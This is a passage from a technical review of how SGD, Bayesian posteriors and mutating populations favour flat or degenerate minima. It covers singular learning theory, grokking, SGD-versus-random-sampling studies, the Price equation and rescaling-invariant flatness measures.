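where X is the position of the weights, V is a loss that is never negative, and B is random motion of equal strength in every direction. β is one over the learning rate, so a large β means small steps. This motion has a natural weighting of exp(−βV), which has the same form as the posterior with β in place of n. Larsson works out how the weights should move when they start at a solution and β is very large.

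His main example has two weights, a and b. In one version, the loss is V = a⁴b², which is zero along both axes, so the solutions form a cross. When the weights move off the a-axis, the loss rises as b², and the learning coefficient λ is ½. When they move off the b-axis, the loss rises as a⁴ and λ is ¼, so the b-axis is more degenerate.

Suppose the weights start on the a-axis at a = 1. Noise pushes b away from zero and the gradient pulls it back, and the two quickly balance at an average loss of 1/(2β), whatever the value of a. The slope of the loss V in the a direction is 4V/a. Multiplying this slope by β and substituting the average loss for V gives a steady push of 2/a towards the crossing. The push exists because the valley gets wider as a shrinks, which gives b more room to fluctuate.

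The push grows without limit near a = 0, so the weights always reach the crossing. From a = 1 this takes half a unit of time on average, where one unit is 1/η² training steps. At a learning rate η of 0.01, that is about 5,000 steps if the gradient noise has a variance of 2 in each direction. The weights then move onto the b-axis and, in the limit of tiny steps, never leave it. They are pushed towards the crossing there too, but the push is only 1/(2b), too weak to hold them at the crossing.

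If the loss is a²b² instead, the two axes are equally degenerate, and the crossing is more degenerate than either because it has a higher multiplicity. The weights reach the crossing and stay there.

Larsson extends this to any analytic loss, meaning one that can be written as a power series near every point. He divides the zero-loss set into parts with the same λ and multiplicity, and derives a candidate random motion for each part. The motion can leave a part only by entering a more degenerate one or leaving the region under study. This suggests that the weights move through more and more degenerate parts until they reach the most degenerate one connected to the starting point by a continuous path of solutions. A posterior would also account for solutions that no such path reaches.

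The walk also favours some solutions over others within each part. Where the solutions form a smooth set and the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to it, this preference depends on the product of the curvatures in those directions, as the Bayesian formula does. Label noise in SGD instead causes a drift that reduces the sum of these curvatures, so the walk and SGD with label noise can rank the same solutions differently.

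#### What the result leaves open

Larsson proves that a quantity that characterises the motion converges on each part of the set. He doesn't prove that the walk itself converges to his candidate, or that the motions on different parts join into a single process.

The noise in Larsson's theory is equally strong in every direction and never stops. SGD's noise varies with direction and disappears if the network fits every example exactly. Larsson says that noise proportional to the Hessian is an important case his methods don't cover. The difference can matter, although it need not weaken the preference for simple solutions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites a result by Wang and Jacot that, in deep linear networks, SGD's noise can't take the weight matrices from a lower rank back to a higher one, whereas Langevin noise sometimes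 can. Larsson's theory also doesn't cover networks with ReLU units, because their loss isn't analytic.

Finally, the walk depends on the loss on one fixed training set, while Watanabe's results on generalisation concern the expected loss over the data distribution. A small dataset barely constrains the weights, so a solution could be highly degenerate on the training set and still predict badly on new examples. Larsson leaves open how the two losses are connected.

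### The problem of the opposing staircases

Gradient descent can also find simple solutions first without any noise. In a deep linear network that starts with small weights, training learns the strongest patterns in the data before the weaker ones. Levine describes the exact solution for a network with two layers, in which the learned strength a of a pattern with true strength s follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

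where τ sets the speed of learning. If τ is 1 and every pattern starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04, one of strength 2 at 1.90 and one of strength 1 at 3.45. When these times are far enough apart, the training error falls like a staircase, with long plateaus near saddle points, where the loss is level but still slopes down in some directions further out.

Levine's open problem, "Opposing staircases", asks whether a Bayesian measure of complexity steps up each time the loss steps down. If it does, gradient descent moves through the solutions from simple to complex, in the same order as the posterior would as data accumulate. That would link the two exactly in a model where mathematicians can calculate both. If complexity sometimes falls as the loss falls, the correspondence fails even in this simple model, and similar staircases in larger networks would need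 another explanation.

The first difficulty is defining complexity at a saddle. The learning coefficient depends on how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the loss tolerance ε goes to zero. Near a saddle, some weights have a lower loss than the saddle itself, so this volume doesn't shrink to zero. Levine suggests counting only the weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and measuring how fast their volume shrinks as ε does.

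A calculation that isn't in Levine's paper suggests that this candidate won't give a rising staircase in general. Take the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)². If training starts near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss stays near ½ for a while before falling to zero. Near the saddle, the loss differs from ½ by about ab, so the volume of weights with loss within ε of ½ shrinks roughly as ε ln(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. The exponent at the solution is ½, so the candidate falls along with the loss. It also can't exceed 1 at any saddle, in a network of any size, because the weights with the same loss as the saddle form a surface with only one dimension fewer than the whole space. The candidate would therefore hardly distinguish one plateau from the next.

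As a first check, Levine proposes running the usual estimator of λ along a simulated staircase. In the two-weight network, the estimate should be negative at the saddle, because the sampler finds weights with lower loss, and positive at the solution. The estimate would rise even though the exponent falls, so a rising estimate wouldn't settle the question.

### Stagewise learning in a gridworld

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends Watanabe's formula to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss. The formula then predicts that a Bayesian learner will move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. The paper reports a matching pattern in training, with regret falling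 in steps as complexity rises in steps.

They tested whether ordinary gradient training does the same. A network with 15 convolutional layers controlled a mouse in a grid of 11 by 11 open cells, and the mouse earned more the sooner it reached a piece of cheese. In 40 percent of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Training typically paused at two simpler policies before finding the best one. In 25 runs, the estimates of λ were:

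| Policy | Mean λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left with equal probability | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Head for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The differences are large compared with the variation between runs, and λ rose sharply as regret fell. However, Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they gave the highest proportion of runs with both transitions. When they discounted the mouse's delayed rewards less, some runs skipped the middle policy.

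The experiment is better evidence for the order of learning than for its cause. The first policy ignores the cheese's position, while the best policy has to use it in every state, so we might expect almost any gradual learner to find the simpler policy first. The deep linear network also learns from simple to complex, even though it doesn't sample from a posterior. The theorem applies to local minima, but a policy that training later leaves may be at a saddle point. Elliott and colleagues call the precise relationship between the posterior and SGD an open challenge.

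The estimated λ also fell gradually late in the third stage, while the policy barely changed. This is a more direct sign of a preference for degenerate weights, because here degeneracy increased without performance getting worse.

### Grokking at a fixed dataset size

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs badly on new examples for a long time, then improves abruptly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* interprets grokking as a move from a memorising solution with high λ to a generalising one with lower λ.

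Its main experiment used addition modulo 53, in which sums wrap round to zero at 53. The researchers trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units from 100 random starts and estimated λ from the training data alone. After the network fitted the training examples, λ rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on held-out examples rose sharply.

The decline is what we would expect from a preference for degenerate solutions, since training accuracy was already almost constant. But the dataset was fixed, so the posterior did not change during training. If it favoured the generalising solution, SGD spent a long time in a region of low posterior probability before reaching that solution. The study acknowledges this and separates the question of which solution the posterior prefers from when SGD reaches it.

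Its formulas also don't settle the first question. For this network, they give a λ of at most about 27,000 for memorisation and about 81,000 for a typical generalising solution, which is the opposite of the proposed order. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first treats one layer as frozen. The second would also be lower if the solution effectively used fewer of the 1,024 hidden units, but it would fall below the first only if the solution used about 343 or fewer.

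The researchers also used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and could itself favour the generalising solution. After generalisation, λ kept falling while the Hessian trace began to rise, so the network was becoming both more degenerate and sharper. They attribute the difference between these trends partly to weight decay.

### SGD compared with random sampling

Another way to test the Bayesian account is to compare the solutions SGD finds with those found by drawing weights at random. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) made an early comparison on functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Two variants of SGD found each function about as often as would random sampling from the weights that give zero training error.

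Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, did this on a much larger scale. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment on two-class versions of tasks such as recognising digits, clothing or the sentiment of film reviews. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of test examples. They then compared how often SGD found each function with that function's posterior probability. They estimated the posterior probability with a Gaussian process, a model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width.

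The two probabilities agreed closely across several architectures and optimisers, even though the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The most probable functions tend to be simple and accurate. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise mainly because the architecture is biased towards simple functions, and that SGD's own biases are a second-order effect. For example, changing the batch size altered the probabilities slightly, and adjusting the learning rate could compensate for this.

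This is strong evidence about which solutions training reaches first, but weaker evidence about whether it prefers flat ones. Most experiments stopped training at the first pass through the data with no errors, which left little time for a slow drift along the solutions. The experiments also compared functions, not weights, so SGD could find each function at a rate equal to its posterior probability and still prefer the flatter of the many weight settings that produce it.

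#### Guess and Check

A cruder test replaces training with "Guess and Check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* reports that Chiang and colleagues (2022) found that networks chosen this way generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent on very simple tasks. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that training often finds good solutions because they occupy more of weight space. The method is practical only for small problems. If every labelling of 30 two-class examples were equally likely, only about one guess in a billion would fit.

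Later results conflict. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of a neural network. They proved that Guess and Check generalises worse as the network gets wider, and that gradient descent can do better. *Deep lifts* (2026) describes findings on both sides. Peleg and Hein found that extra width helped SGD but not randomly drawn networks in some settings. Buzaglo and colleagues showed that randomly drawn networks generalise when the data contain no noise and the architecture can represent the true rule.

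The amount of data may explain part of the conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how many settings of a binary network have each combination of training and test accuracy. Across several architectures and datasets, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This supports the volume hypothesis for larger datasets, but the test is also less demanding there, because two different methods can do equally well when the data rule out most bad solutions.

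### How much SGD adds

Minibatch noise seems to improve generalisation slightly. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), networks trained with batches of 32 and 2,048 all fitted the training data perfectly, but their test accuracies differed by 2.25 percentage points, close to the gap Keskar and colleagues found. The 2026 study also reports a far larger gap between small-batch and full-batch training, 85.5 percent against 32.7. But its full-batch run never fitted the training data well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

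*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) uses the similarity between SGD and random sampling to justify explaining generalisation without reference to the optimiser. That goes too far if it means that gradient descent adds nothing. Comparing batch sizes shows only the effect of noise, because both runs follow the gradient. The theorem on matrix factorisation shows that following the gradient can matter. The deep linear network shows one way it could, since it learns strong patterns first when its initial weights are small.

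For most of the tasks in these comparisons, though, architecture and initialisation probably account for most of the preference for simple functions. So a low λ in a trained network is weak evidence that noise moved the weights into a large, degenerate region. Training may have ended up there because such regions take up so much of weight space. To detect the effect of noise, experimenters would have to start several runs from the same solution, vary only the noise, and track λ long enough to see the slow drift.

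## Selection on a population compared with noise on a single trajectory

Suppose someone starts a thousand training runs in each of two valleys, one with curvature 100 and the other with curvature 1. Each valley will still hold a thousand runs at the end unless noise carries some over a rim. A run that noise pushes partway up the steep wall slides back down.

Now let the walkers be organisms and the loss be minus log fitness, so that a fitness peak becomes a valley. Births balance deaths at the bottom of both valleys, and mutation moves each offspring by a random step with standard deviation σ = 0.01. The growth-rate formula for Gaussian peaks implies that, once a population's spread has settled, the population shrinks at a rate of about σ√h/2 per generation, where h is the curvature. After 100 generations, about 7 of the thousand organisms remain in the steep valley and 607 in the gentle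 one. No organism has crossed between the valleys, and the gentle one holds more organisms because fewer of its lineages have died out.

### Growth with killing and drift without it

Let y be the density of organisms at each point w of a continuous space of genotypes, and let L(w) be the rate at which a line at w shrinks. Then

∂y/∂t = (σ²/2) ∇²y − L y.

The term containing ∇²y, the sum of the second derivatives of y, describes how mutation spreads organisms out without changing their number. The term −Ly removes organisms where L is positive, which mathematicians call "killing", and adds them where L is negative.

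*Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) calls equations of this type replicator–mutator equations. They also appear in machine learning, where *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives one as the limit of a genetic-type algorithm with small mutations and weak selection. In that version, walkers multiply at a rate that depends on their fitness and die at the same rate everywhere, which keeps their total number constant. The uniform death rate doesn't change which valley ends up with the most walkers.

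For SGD, Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, replace the separate steps with continuous motion and assume that the gradient noise has variance 1 in every direction. If p is the probability density of the weights and η the learning rate, then

∂p/∂t = (η/2) ∇²p + ∇·(p∇L),

where one unit of time is 1/η training steps. The last term describes the flow downhill. Both terms only move probability from place to place, so the total stays at 1. The equation has no counterpart to −Ly.

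### Turning one equation into the other

A standard change of variables does link the two. If we write p as ψ exp(−L/η), then ψ obeys an equation with killing, but the death rate is no longer L. Working it out from the equation of Shi and colleagues gives

U = ½(‖∇L‖²/η − tr H),

where tr H is the sum of the curvatures. In a one-dimensional valley of curvature h, this is ½(h²x²/η − h) at distance x from the bottom. It is negative at the bottom, so walkers multiply there, and they die beyond a distance of √(η/h). With η = 0.01, a valley of curvature 100 has a birth rate of 50 at the bottom and deaths beyond 0.01. A valley of curvature 1 has a birth rate of 0.5 and deaths beyond 0.1.

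The steeper valley is therefore better at the bottom but narrower, as in survival of the flattest. Here, however, the two effects cancel exactly, so the overall growth rate is zero in both valleys, whatever their curvature.

Conversely, we can look for a loss on which SGD would imitate a mutating population. Near a peak with curvatures h_i, the matching loss has curvatures σ√h_i and the matching learning rate is σ². With σ = 0.01, curvatures of 100 and 1 become 0.1 and 0.01, so SGD would have to run on a different loss.

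For a general landscape, we would need to know the settled population before we could write this loss down. Physicists meet the same problem in quantum mechanics. *A Schrödinger Equation for Evolutionary Dynamics* (2023) shows that the settled population corresponds to a ground state, the lowest-energy state of a quantum particle. *Self-concordant Schrödinger operators* (2025) explains that the ground state of a Schrödinger operator with an arbitrary potential isn't known in advance, but when the operator comes from noisy descent, the ground state is known to be the square root of the long-run distribution.

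A walker on the matching loss moves as the ancestors of long-lasting lineages did. The gradient pushes the walker towards regions where lineages survive. No such force acts on individuals in the population, but lineages that wander too far from these regions die out.

### Three penalties for curvature

The different mechanisms penalize steepness differently. The comparison below is original to this report and combines results from separate papers. For the population, it extends Harris's growth rate to a peak with unequal curvatures by adding up the losses in each direction. In *Dynamics of adaptation in an anisotropic phenotype-fitness landscape*, Hamel, Lavigne and colleagues study the full dynamics of such populations, a case they describe as largely unexplored.

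The test compares a lopsided valley, with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, to an even one, with curvatures of 2 and 2. Both have the same minimum loss. For SGD, v is the variance of the label noise, which we assume is equal on all outputs, and B is the batch size.

| Process | Penalty | Lopsided (100, 0.01) | Even (2, 2) | Preferred valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutating population | (σ/2) Σ√h_i | 5.05σ | 1.41σ | Even |
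| Bayesian posterior | ½ Σ ln h_i | 0 | 0.69 | Lopsided |
| SGD with label noise | (ηv/4B) Σh_i | 100.01 × ηv/4B | 4 × ηv/4B | Even |

The posterior gives the lopsided valley twice the probability of the even one because the lopsided valley has twice the volume. Its length in the gentle direction more than makes up for its narrowness in the steep one. In a mutating population, extra room in the gentle direction cannot offset the deaths in the steep one, because making the gentle direction completely flat removes at most the small loss it was causing.

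Each new observation multiplies a hypothesis's share of the posterior by how well the hypothesis predicted the data, much as selection multiplies a genotype's share of a population by its fitness. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* considers fitness functions that penalise a poor fit to data. But Bayesian updating with fixed weights has no mutation, so a hypothesis next to a cliff is not penalised for producing mutants with lower fitness. Width matters only because a wide valley contains more hypotheses.

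The logarithm in the table also applies only with enough data. With the earlier bell-curve prior, under which each direction adds ½ ln(1 + nh) to the free energy, the even valley has the higher posterior probability until the number of examples, n, reaches about 32. With so few examples, the prior limits how far the weights can spread in the lopsided valley's gentle direction, so that direction does little to raise the valley's probability.

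The population and label-noise SGD agree in the table, but they can disagree. Given valleys with curvatures (9, 0.01) and (4, 4), the population favors the first because its square roots sum to 3.1 rather than 4, while SGD favors the second because its curvatures sum to 8 rather than 9.01. The plain sum also gives the average damage from a single round of random noise, so label-noise SGD in effect ranks valleys by the damage one generation of mutation would cause, before selection has shaped the cloud.

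Adam comes closer to the population's formula. Under label noise, its slow drift reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, and those entries equal the curvatures if the valley's axes line up with the weights. The square root arises in Adam because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient, and in a population because its members spread further in directions of low curvature.

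### Giving up height for width

In a mutating population, a penalty can make a worse solution win, not just decide between equally good ones. With a mutation size of σ = 0.01, the even valley has a growth advantage of about 0.036 per generation over the lopsided one, so it wins even if its best genotype is 3.5 percent less fit. If mutations were a tenth as large, the fitness deficit it could overcome would also be about a tenth as large. On a neutral network, all viable genotypes are equally fit, so robustness only breaks ties.

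A posterior can also favor a valley with more volume over one with lower loss, but the difference in loss that a given advantage in volume can offset shrinks as data accumulate. The lopsided valley's advantage of 0.69 offsets a difference of 0.69/n, which is 0.00007 with 10,000 examples. Large networks can have far greater differences in volume, so the difference in loss that they offset needn't be negligible.

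SGD with label noise mostly selects among solutions with equal loss, because its slow drift follows a connected set of solutions. At a finite learning rate, it also loses a little accuracy. For example, the network with two weights a and b should satisfy ab = 1. With η = 0.01, batches of one and label noise of standard deviation 0.5, the effective loss is lowest where ab is about 0.99875. The loss without label noise is about 0.0000008 higher there than at ab = 1, but the weights are slightly smaller and the position is slightly flatter.

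The loss could rise far more if the weights left an unstable valley. A learning rate that is too large for a valley's curvature drives them out however deep the valley is. This limits the curvature that training can tolerate, but it doesn't trade off the depth of one valley against the width of another. That trade-off does occur in a population with members in both valleys, and in a posterior.

### The closest formal match

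Free fitness and Bayesian free energy both favor width, and the distributions behind them have the same form. When mutations are rare, the long-run distribution over genotypes looks like a Bayesian posterior, with log fitness F in place of the negative loss and twice the effective population size, 2N_e, in place of the sample size n.

Near a smooth peak in a continuous space of traits, the integrals are therefore the same too, and both give ½ Σ ln h_i. SGD with equal noise in every direction gives the same term if it runs for long enough. Shi and colleagues show that its long-run distribution is proportional to exp(−2L/η).

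| | Rare mutation | Posterior | SGD with equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a point | exp(2N_e F) | exp(−nL) | exp(−2L/η) |
| What sharpens the preference for height | Larger population | More data | Lower learning rate |
| Average shortfall with d curved directions | d/(4N_e) | d/(2n) | dη/4 |

The weights in the table assume a uniform prior and unbiased mutation. None of the average shortfalls depends on the curvatures. Walkers wander further on a broad peak than on a narrow one, exactly far enough that their average height below the top is the same on both.

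Population geneticists have also found this result. In Fisher's geometric model, organisms are points in a space of traits, and fitness falls with distance from an optimum. *The inevitability of unconditionally deleterious substitutions during adaptation* (2013) gives the average fitness at equilibrium as about −d/(2N) for d traits and N individuals. That agrees with the table for the Moran model, where N_e is about half of N. With ten traits and a thousand individuals, average fitness is 0.005 below its maximum.

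The same mathematics holds in degenerate landscapes with the learning coefficient λ in place of d/2, so the shortfall becomes about λ/(2N_e) for the population and λ/n for the posterior. Watanabe's theory should therefore apply directly to free fitness in a continuous space, although real genotypes are discrete and the approximation would eventually fail.

Evolution most resembles Bayesian learning when mutation is rare, which is awkward for the analogy with survival of the flattest because rare mutation removes the selection for robustness. When mutation is rare, the share of time that a population spends at a genotype in the long run doesn't depend on how many of that genotype's mutants are viable.

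SGD may also never reach the distribution in the table. For losses with several valleys, Shi and colleagues find that SGD approaches this distribution at a rate roughly proportional to exp(−2D/η), where D depends only on the loss. If D is 0.5, halving the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the approach about 22,000 times slower. A population that already occupies both valleys avoids this delay, because the cloud in one valley can outgrow the cloud in the other without crossing the barrier between them.

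### An equivalence for rare mutation

Kucharavy and colleagues prove their equivalence between evolution and SGD under the assumption that population size times mutation rate is below 1. Bloom and colleagues explain that, for proteins, selection in this regime doesn't distinguish robust genotypes from fragile ones. Kucharavy and colleagues also assume strong selection, which reduces the weight of sequence entropy in free fitness.

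The "population" in their theorem is the number of random changes that the algorithm tries on one network before choosing a step, not a group of competing organisms. The theorem also requires a nonzero gradient, so it doesn't apply at the minima themselves, where the question of flatness arises.

The chosen step would come close to the SGD step only with an enormous number of tries. Kucharavy and colleagues calculate the chance that a random direction falls within a given angle of the gradient. In 100 dimensions, their formula gives less than one chance in 10³⁰ of falling within 30 degrees. They argue that training large networks takes far fewer tries in practice, because many different directions lower the loss.

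To test this, they used an evolutionary algorithm to train a network with 9,854 weights to recognise handwritten digits, trying 20 random changes per step. Accuracy rose from 10 percent to over 60 percent in about 800 steps. SGD reached 85 percent in roughly two passes through the data. The evolutionary algorithm scored each change on all 60,000 training images, so it needed about 960 million image evaluations, some 8,000 times as many as SGD. The experiment shows that random search can train such a network, but not that it follows SGD's path or ends in the same kind of minimum.

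#### What their flatness tests measured

Kucharavy and colleagues did measure flatness, but only in networks that they had trained with SGD. They compared three designs on eight of the ten digits:

- a wide network with batches of 4 and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- a wide network with batches of 128 and no dropout
- a narrow network with batches of 128 and no dropout

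They moved the weights in random directions, scaled to each layer, and measured how much worse the networks performed. The network trained with dropout and small batches was the flattest. It was also the most robust when they corrupted 10, 25 or 50 percent of the input, but it was no better at learning the two missing digits.

They conclude that a network is flat because it is redundant, with several parts detecting overlapping features, much as a robust genotype tolerates errors. This is plausible, but the flattest network had also trained with 10 percent of its input switched off, which could have made it tolerate corrupted images whether or not its minimum was flat. Learning unseen digits is also a different test from recognising new images of familiar ones, so the result doesn't contradict Keskar and colleagues' finding that flatter solutions did better on new images.

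They also found that longer training didn't make the minima flatter, but their runs were probably too short to show a slow drift towards flatness. At their learning rate of 0.002, the drift would take about 250,000 steps, while ten passes through the data with batches of 32 take 18,750.

Finally, they compared random changes to the weights at different stages of training. About half of the changes improved an untrained network, and none improved a fully trained one. This matches the model of evolution they use, but the same would happen on any smooth surface, because small random steps on a slope go downhill about half the time and every step away from a minimum goes uphill. The match is therefore weak evidence that evolution and SGD favor the same minima.

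### The Price equation

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes a broader claim, that natural selection, Bayesian updating, SGD and Adam are all special cases of one mathematical law. He starts from the Price equation, which divides the change in the average of a trait θ into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ).

Here w is relative fitness, which averages 1. The covariance term accounts for changes in how common each type is. The other term accounts for differences between parents and offspring, such as those caused by mutation.

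Suppose half of a population has θ = 1 and relative fitness 0.5, while the other half has θ = 3 and relative fitness 1.5. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, the average rises from 2 to 2.5, and the covariance is 0.5. Frank rewrites this covariance as Mf, where M is the variance of the trait, here 1, and f is the slope of fitness against the trait, here 0.5. With a term b for bias and a term ξ for noise, his law is

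Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Frank gets to SGD by letting the population's variation shrink until a single set of weights remains. The slope f becomes the gradient of performance, and M becomes a scaling of the step. M is the learning rate in plain gradient descent and the inverse of the Hessian in Newton's method. Frank argues that a population's covariance matrix plays the same geometric role as these scalings.

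Selection and gradient training share a mathematical form, but the terms describe different events. In a population, Mf results from some individuals leaving more offspring than others. A single network has no variation and no competitors, so its covariance term in the original Price equation is zero. All of its movement belongs in E(w Δθ), the term for changes between parent and offspring, which Harris calls the mutation term. Frank's rewriting moves the gradient step into the term that described selection.

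Frank calls forms of the Price equation "simply notational descriptions for change" and says that his law isn't an empirical hypothesis. Because the law fits every process, it can't be used to predict where any particular one will settle. The mutating population, the posterior and label-noise SGD all fit it, yet they settle in different places in the lopsided valley.

He comes closer to a claim about flatness when he discusses noise. He argues that with small batches, the positions one run visits over time act like a population spread out in space. This is true of averages if the run has time to explore, because the fraction of time one walker spends in a region then equals the fraction of independent walkers there at any moment. But independent walkers don't compete. None dies or takes another's place, so this population lacks the deaths that eliminate fragile lineages.

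The same distinction applies to stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from many points late in a training run. Frank suggests that the run visits flat regions more often, which would bring the average closer to them. If so, the preference for flat regions comes from where one walker spends its time and doesn't require competition between walkers.

Some training methods do include competition. Frank describes algorithms that run several learners at once and occasionally replace a weak one with a copy of a strong one. If the copies picked up random changes to their weights before the next comparison, learners in steep valleys would lose more performance, and the algorithm would replace them more often. Survival of the flattest could then operate in the biological sense. The effect would be weak if gradient descent had time to repair the damage before each comparison.

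## What flatness means in genotype space and in weight space

A fitness peak or loss valley is flat if small steps away from it barely change the fitness or loss, so measuring flatness requires defining a small step. In evolution, mutation determines which steps are small. In a neural network, many settings of the weights can compute the same function, but a step that is harmless at one of these settings can ruin the network at another.

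### Mutation as a measure of distance

With an error rate of 1 percent per base, a copy of a 100-base string has about a 0.12 percent chance of being a particular single mutant, and each further difference makes a mutant about 300 times less likely. The matrix Q of mutation probabilities therefore works as a table of distances between genotypes. These distances needn't be symmetric. In the enzyme experiment by Bloom and colleagues, mutations from A to G were far more common than the reverse, so A was in effect closer to G than G was to A.

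Renumbering the genotypes doesn't change any of this, because it reorders the fitnesses and mutation probabilities together and leaves the growth rate Λ the same. Changing the units of a continuous trait makes no difference either. Suppose mutational changes in an animal's length have a standard deviation σ of 0.1 centimetres, and the fitness peak has a curvature h of 4. Mutation then reduces the growth rate by σ√h/2, which is 0.1. In millimetres, σ is 1 and h is 0.04, so the reduction is still 0.1.

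The curvature alone fell by a factor of 100, although the animals did not change. Curvature is therefore uninformative without a step size, in both biology and machine learning.

### How rescaling sharpens a minimum

Different weights can compute the same function partly because a network's hidden units have no fixed order, as *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, gives the same function at another point in weight space. This doesn't affect flatness, because the valley around the new point has the same shape.

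Rescaling the weights changes the shape of a minimum. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to show that almost any minimum of a ReLU network has an equivalent as sharp as we like. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so if we multiply all the weights in the first layer by α and divide all those in the second by α, the two changes cancel. The network gives the same output for every input, including inputs it has never seen, so it generalises exactly as well as before.

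Now move one of the rescaled first-layer weights by δ. This has the same effect as moving the original weight by δ/α. If the original curvature was h, the loss rises by ½h(δ/α)², so the new curvature is h/α². With α = 0.01, a curvature of 1 becomes 10,000. Curvatures in the second layer are multiplied by α² instead. In matrix form, the new Hessian is

H′ = DHD,

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each first-layer weight and α for each second-layer weight. As long as the Hessian at the minimum isn't zero, at least one weight has positive curvature, and a suitable α makes that curvature as large as we like. The largest eigenvalue and the trace grow with it.

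A measure of flatness that ignores a few steep directions still fails in a deeper network, because rescaling the layers can make many directions steep. We can shrink every layer except the one with the fewest weights and enlarge that one to compensate. If the Hessian has 15,000 nonzero curvatures and the smallest layer has 1,000 weights, this can make at least 14,000 of the curvatures arbitrarily large.

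Rescaling also undermines other definitions of flatness. One measures the worst loss within a distance ε of the minimum. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its total length is ε, so the search region includes the point where that layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The worst loss is then at least that of the best constant guess, which makes the minimum look sharp. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition uses the size of the connected region with nearly constant loss. Under this definition every minimum is equally flat, because rescaling produces an endless series of equivalent regions whose total volume is infinite.

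#### What survives the argument

The argument refutes the claim that good generalisation requires low curvature in the usual coordinates. It is compatible with the observation, which Dinh and colleagues accept, that the solutions training finds tend to generalise better when they are flatter, because training may never reach the extremely sharp equivalents. Dinh and colleagues also found no way for layer rescaling to defeat Keskar and colleagues' other measure, which is based on the worst loss found only within a random subspace.

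Rescaling also can't flatten a minimum without limit, because lowering the curvature in one layer raises it in another. Xu and colleagues calculate the lowest possible Hessian trace for a given function in deep linear networks. With two layers, one input of variance 1 and one output, the lowest trace is twice the factor by which the network should multiply its input. A network that triples its input must have a trace of at least 6, compared with 2 for one that copies it. Steeper functions need sharper minima, so some of the measured sharpness comes from the task.

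Weight normalisation is a bigger problem for measures of flatness. This common technique writes a unit's weights as a length s times a direction v/‖v‖, so the length of v has no effect on the function. Yet lengthening v makes the loss around it arbitrarily flat, and shortening v makes it arbitrarily sharp. More generally, Dinh and colleagues show that a change of coordinates can make almost any minimum flatter or sharper than another, so a claim about flatness has to specify the coordinates.

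### Measures that rescaling can't change

A simple repair is to make each step proportional to the weight it changes. Adaptive sharpness, as da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) describe it in *Hide & Seek*, is the largest rise in loss

L(w + δ) − L(w), over all steps with Σ (δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ².

Rescaling a layer now rescales the allowed steps too, so the measure stays the same. If we average over random steps instead of taking the worst, the rise in loss is about ½ρ² Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. A weight of zero can't move, so it adds nothing to the measure even where the loss is very steep. Keskar and colleagues had already scaled the allowed steps partly with the weights, but those steps also had a fixed part, so rescaling can still change their measure.

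Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines weights and curvatures within one layer:

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ tr(H_st), summed over all pairs of rows s and t of the weight matrix.

Here ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ is the inner product of the two rows, and H_st contains the second derivatives that involve both. With a single output, κ is the squared length of the layer's weights times the trace of its Hessian. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) calculates κ only for the last layer, so it misses steep directions in earlier layers.

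The Fisher–Rao norm is √(wᵀFw), where w is the vector of weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the weights do. In a ReLU network without bias terms, increasing all the weights by 1 percent increases the output by about 1 percent for each layer. The norm therefore depends only on the outputs, the number of layers and how sensitive the predictions are to the outputs. Rescaling doesn't change it, but it describes only one direction in the valley, the one that enlarges all the weights together.

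We could instead use F to define distance in every direction. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) credits Jang and colleagues with a Fisher-based sharpness measure that doesn't change under rescaling. It also cites a proof by Kristiadi and colleagues that such invariance always holds if we state our rule for measuring distance and convert it correctly when we change coordinates.

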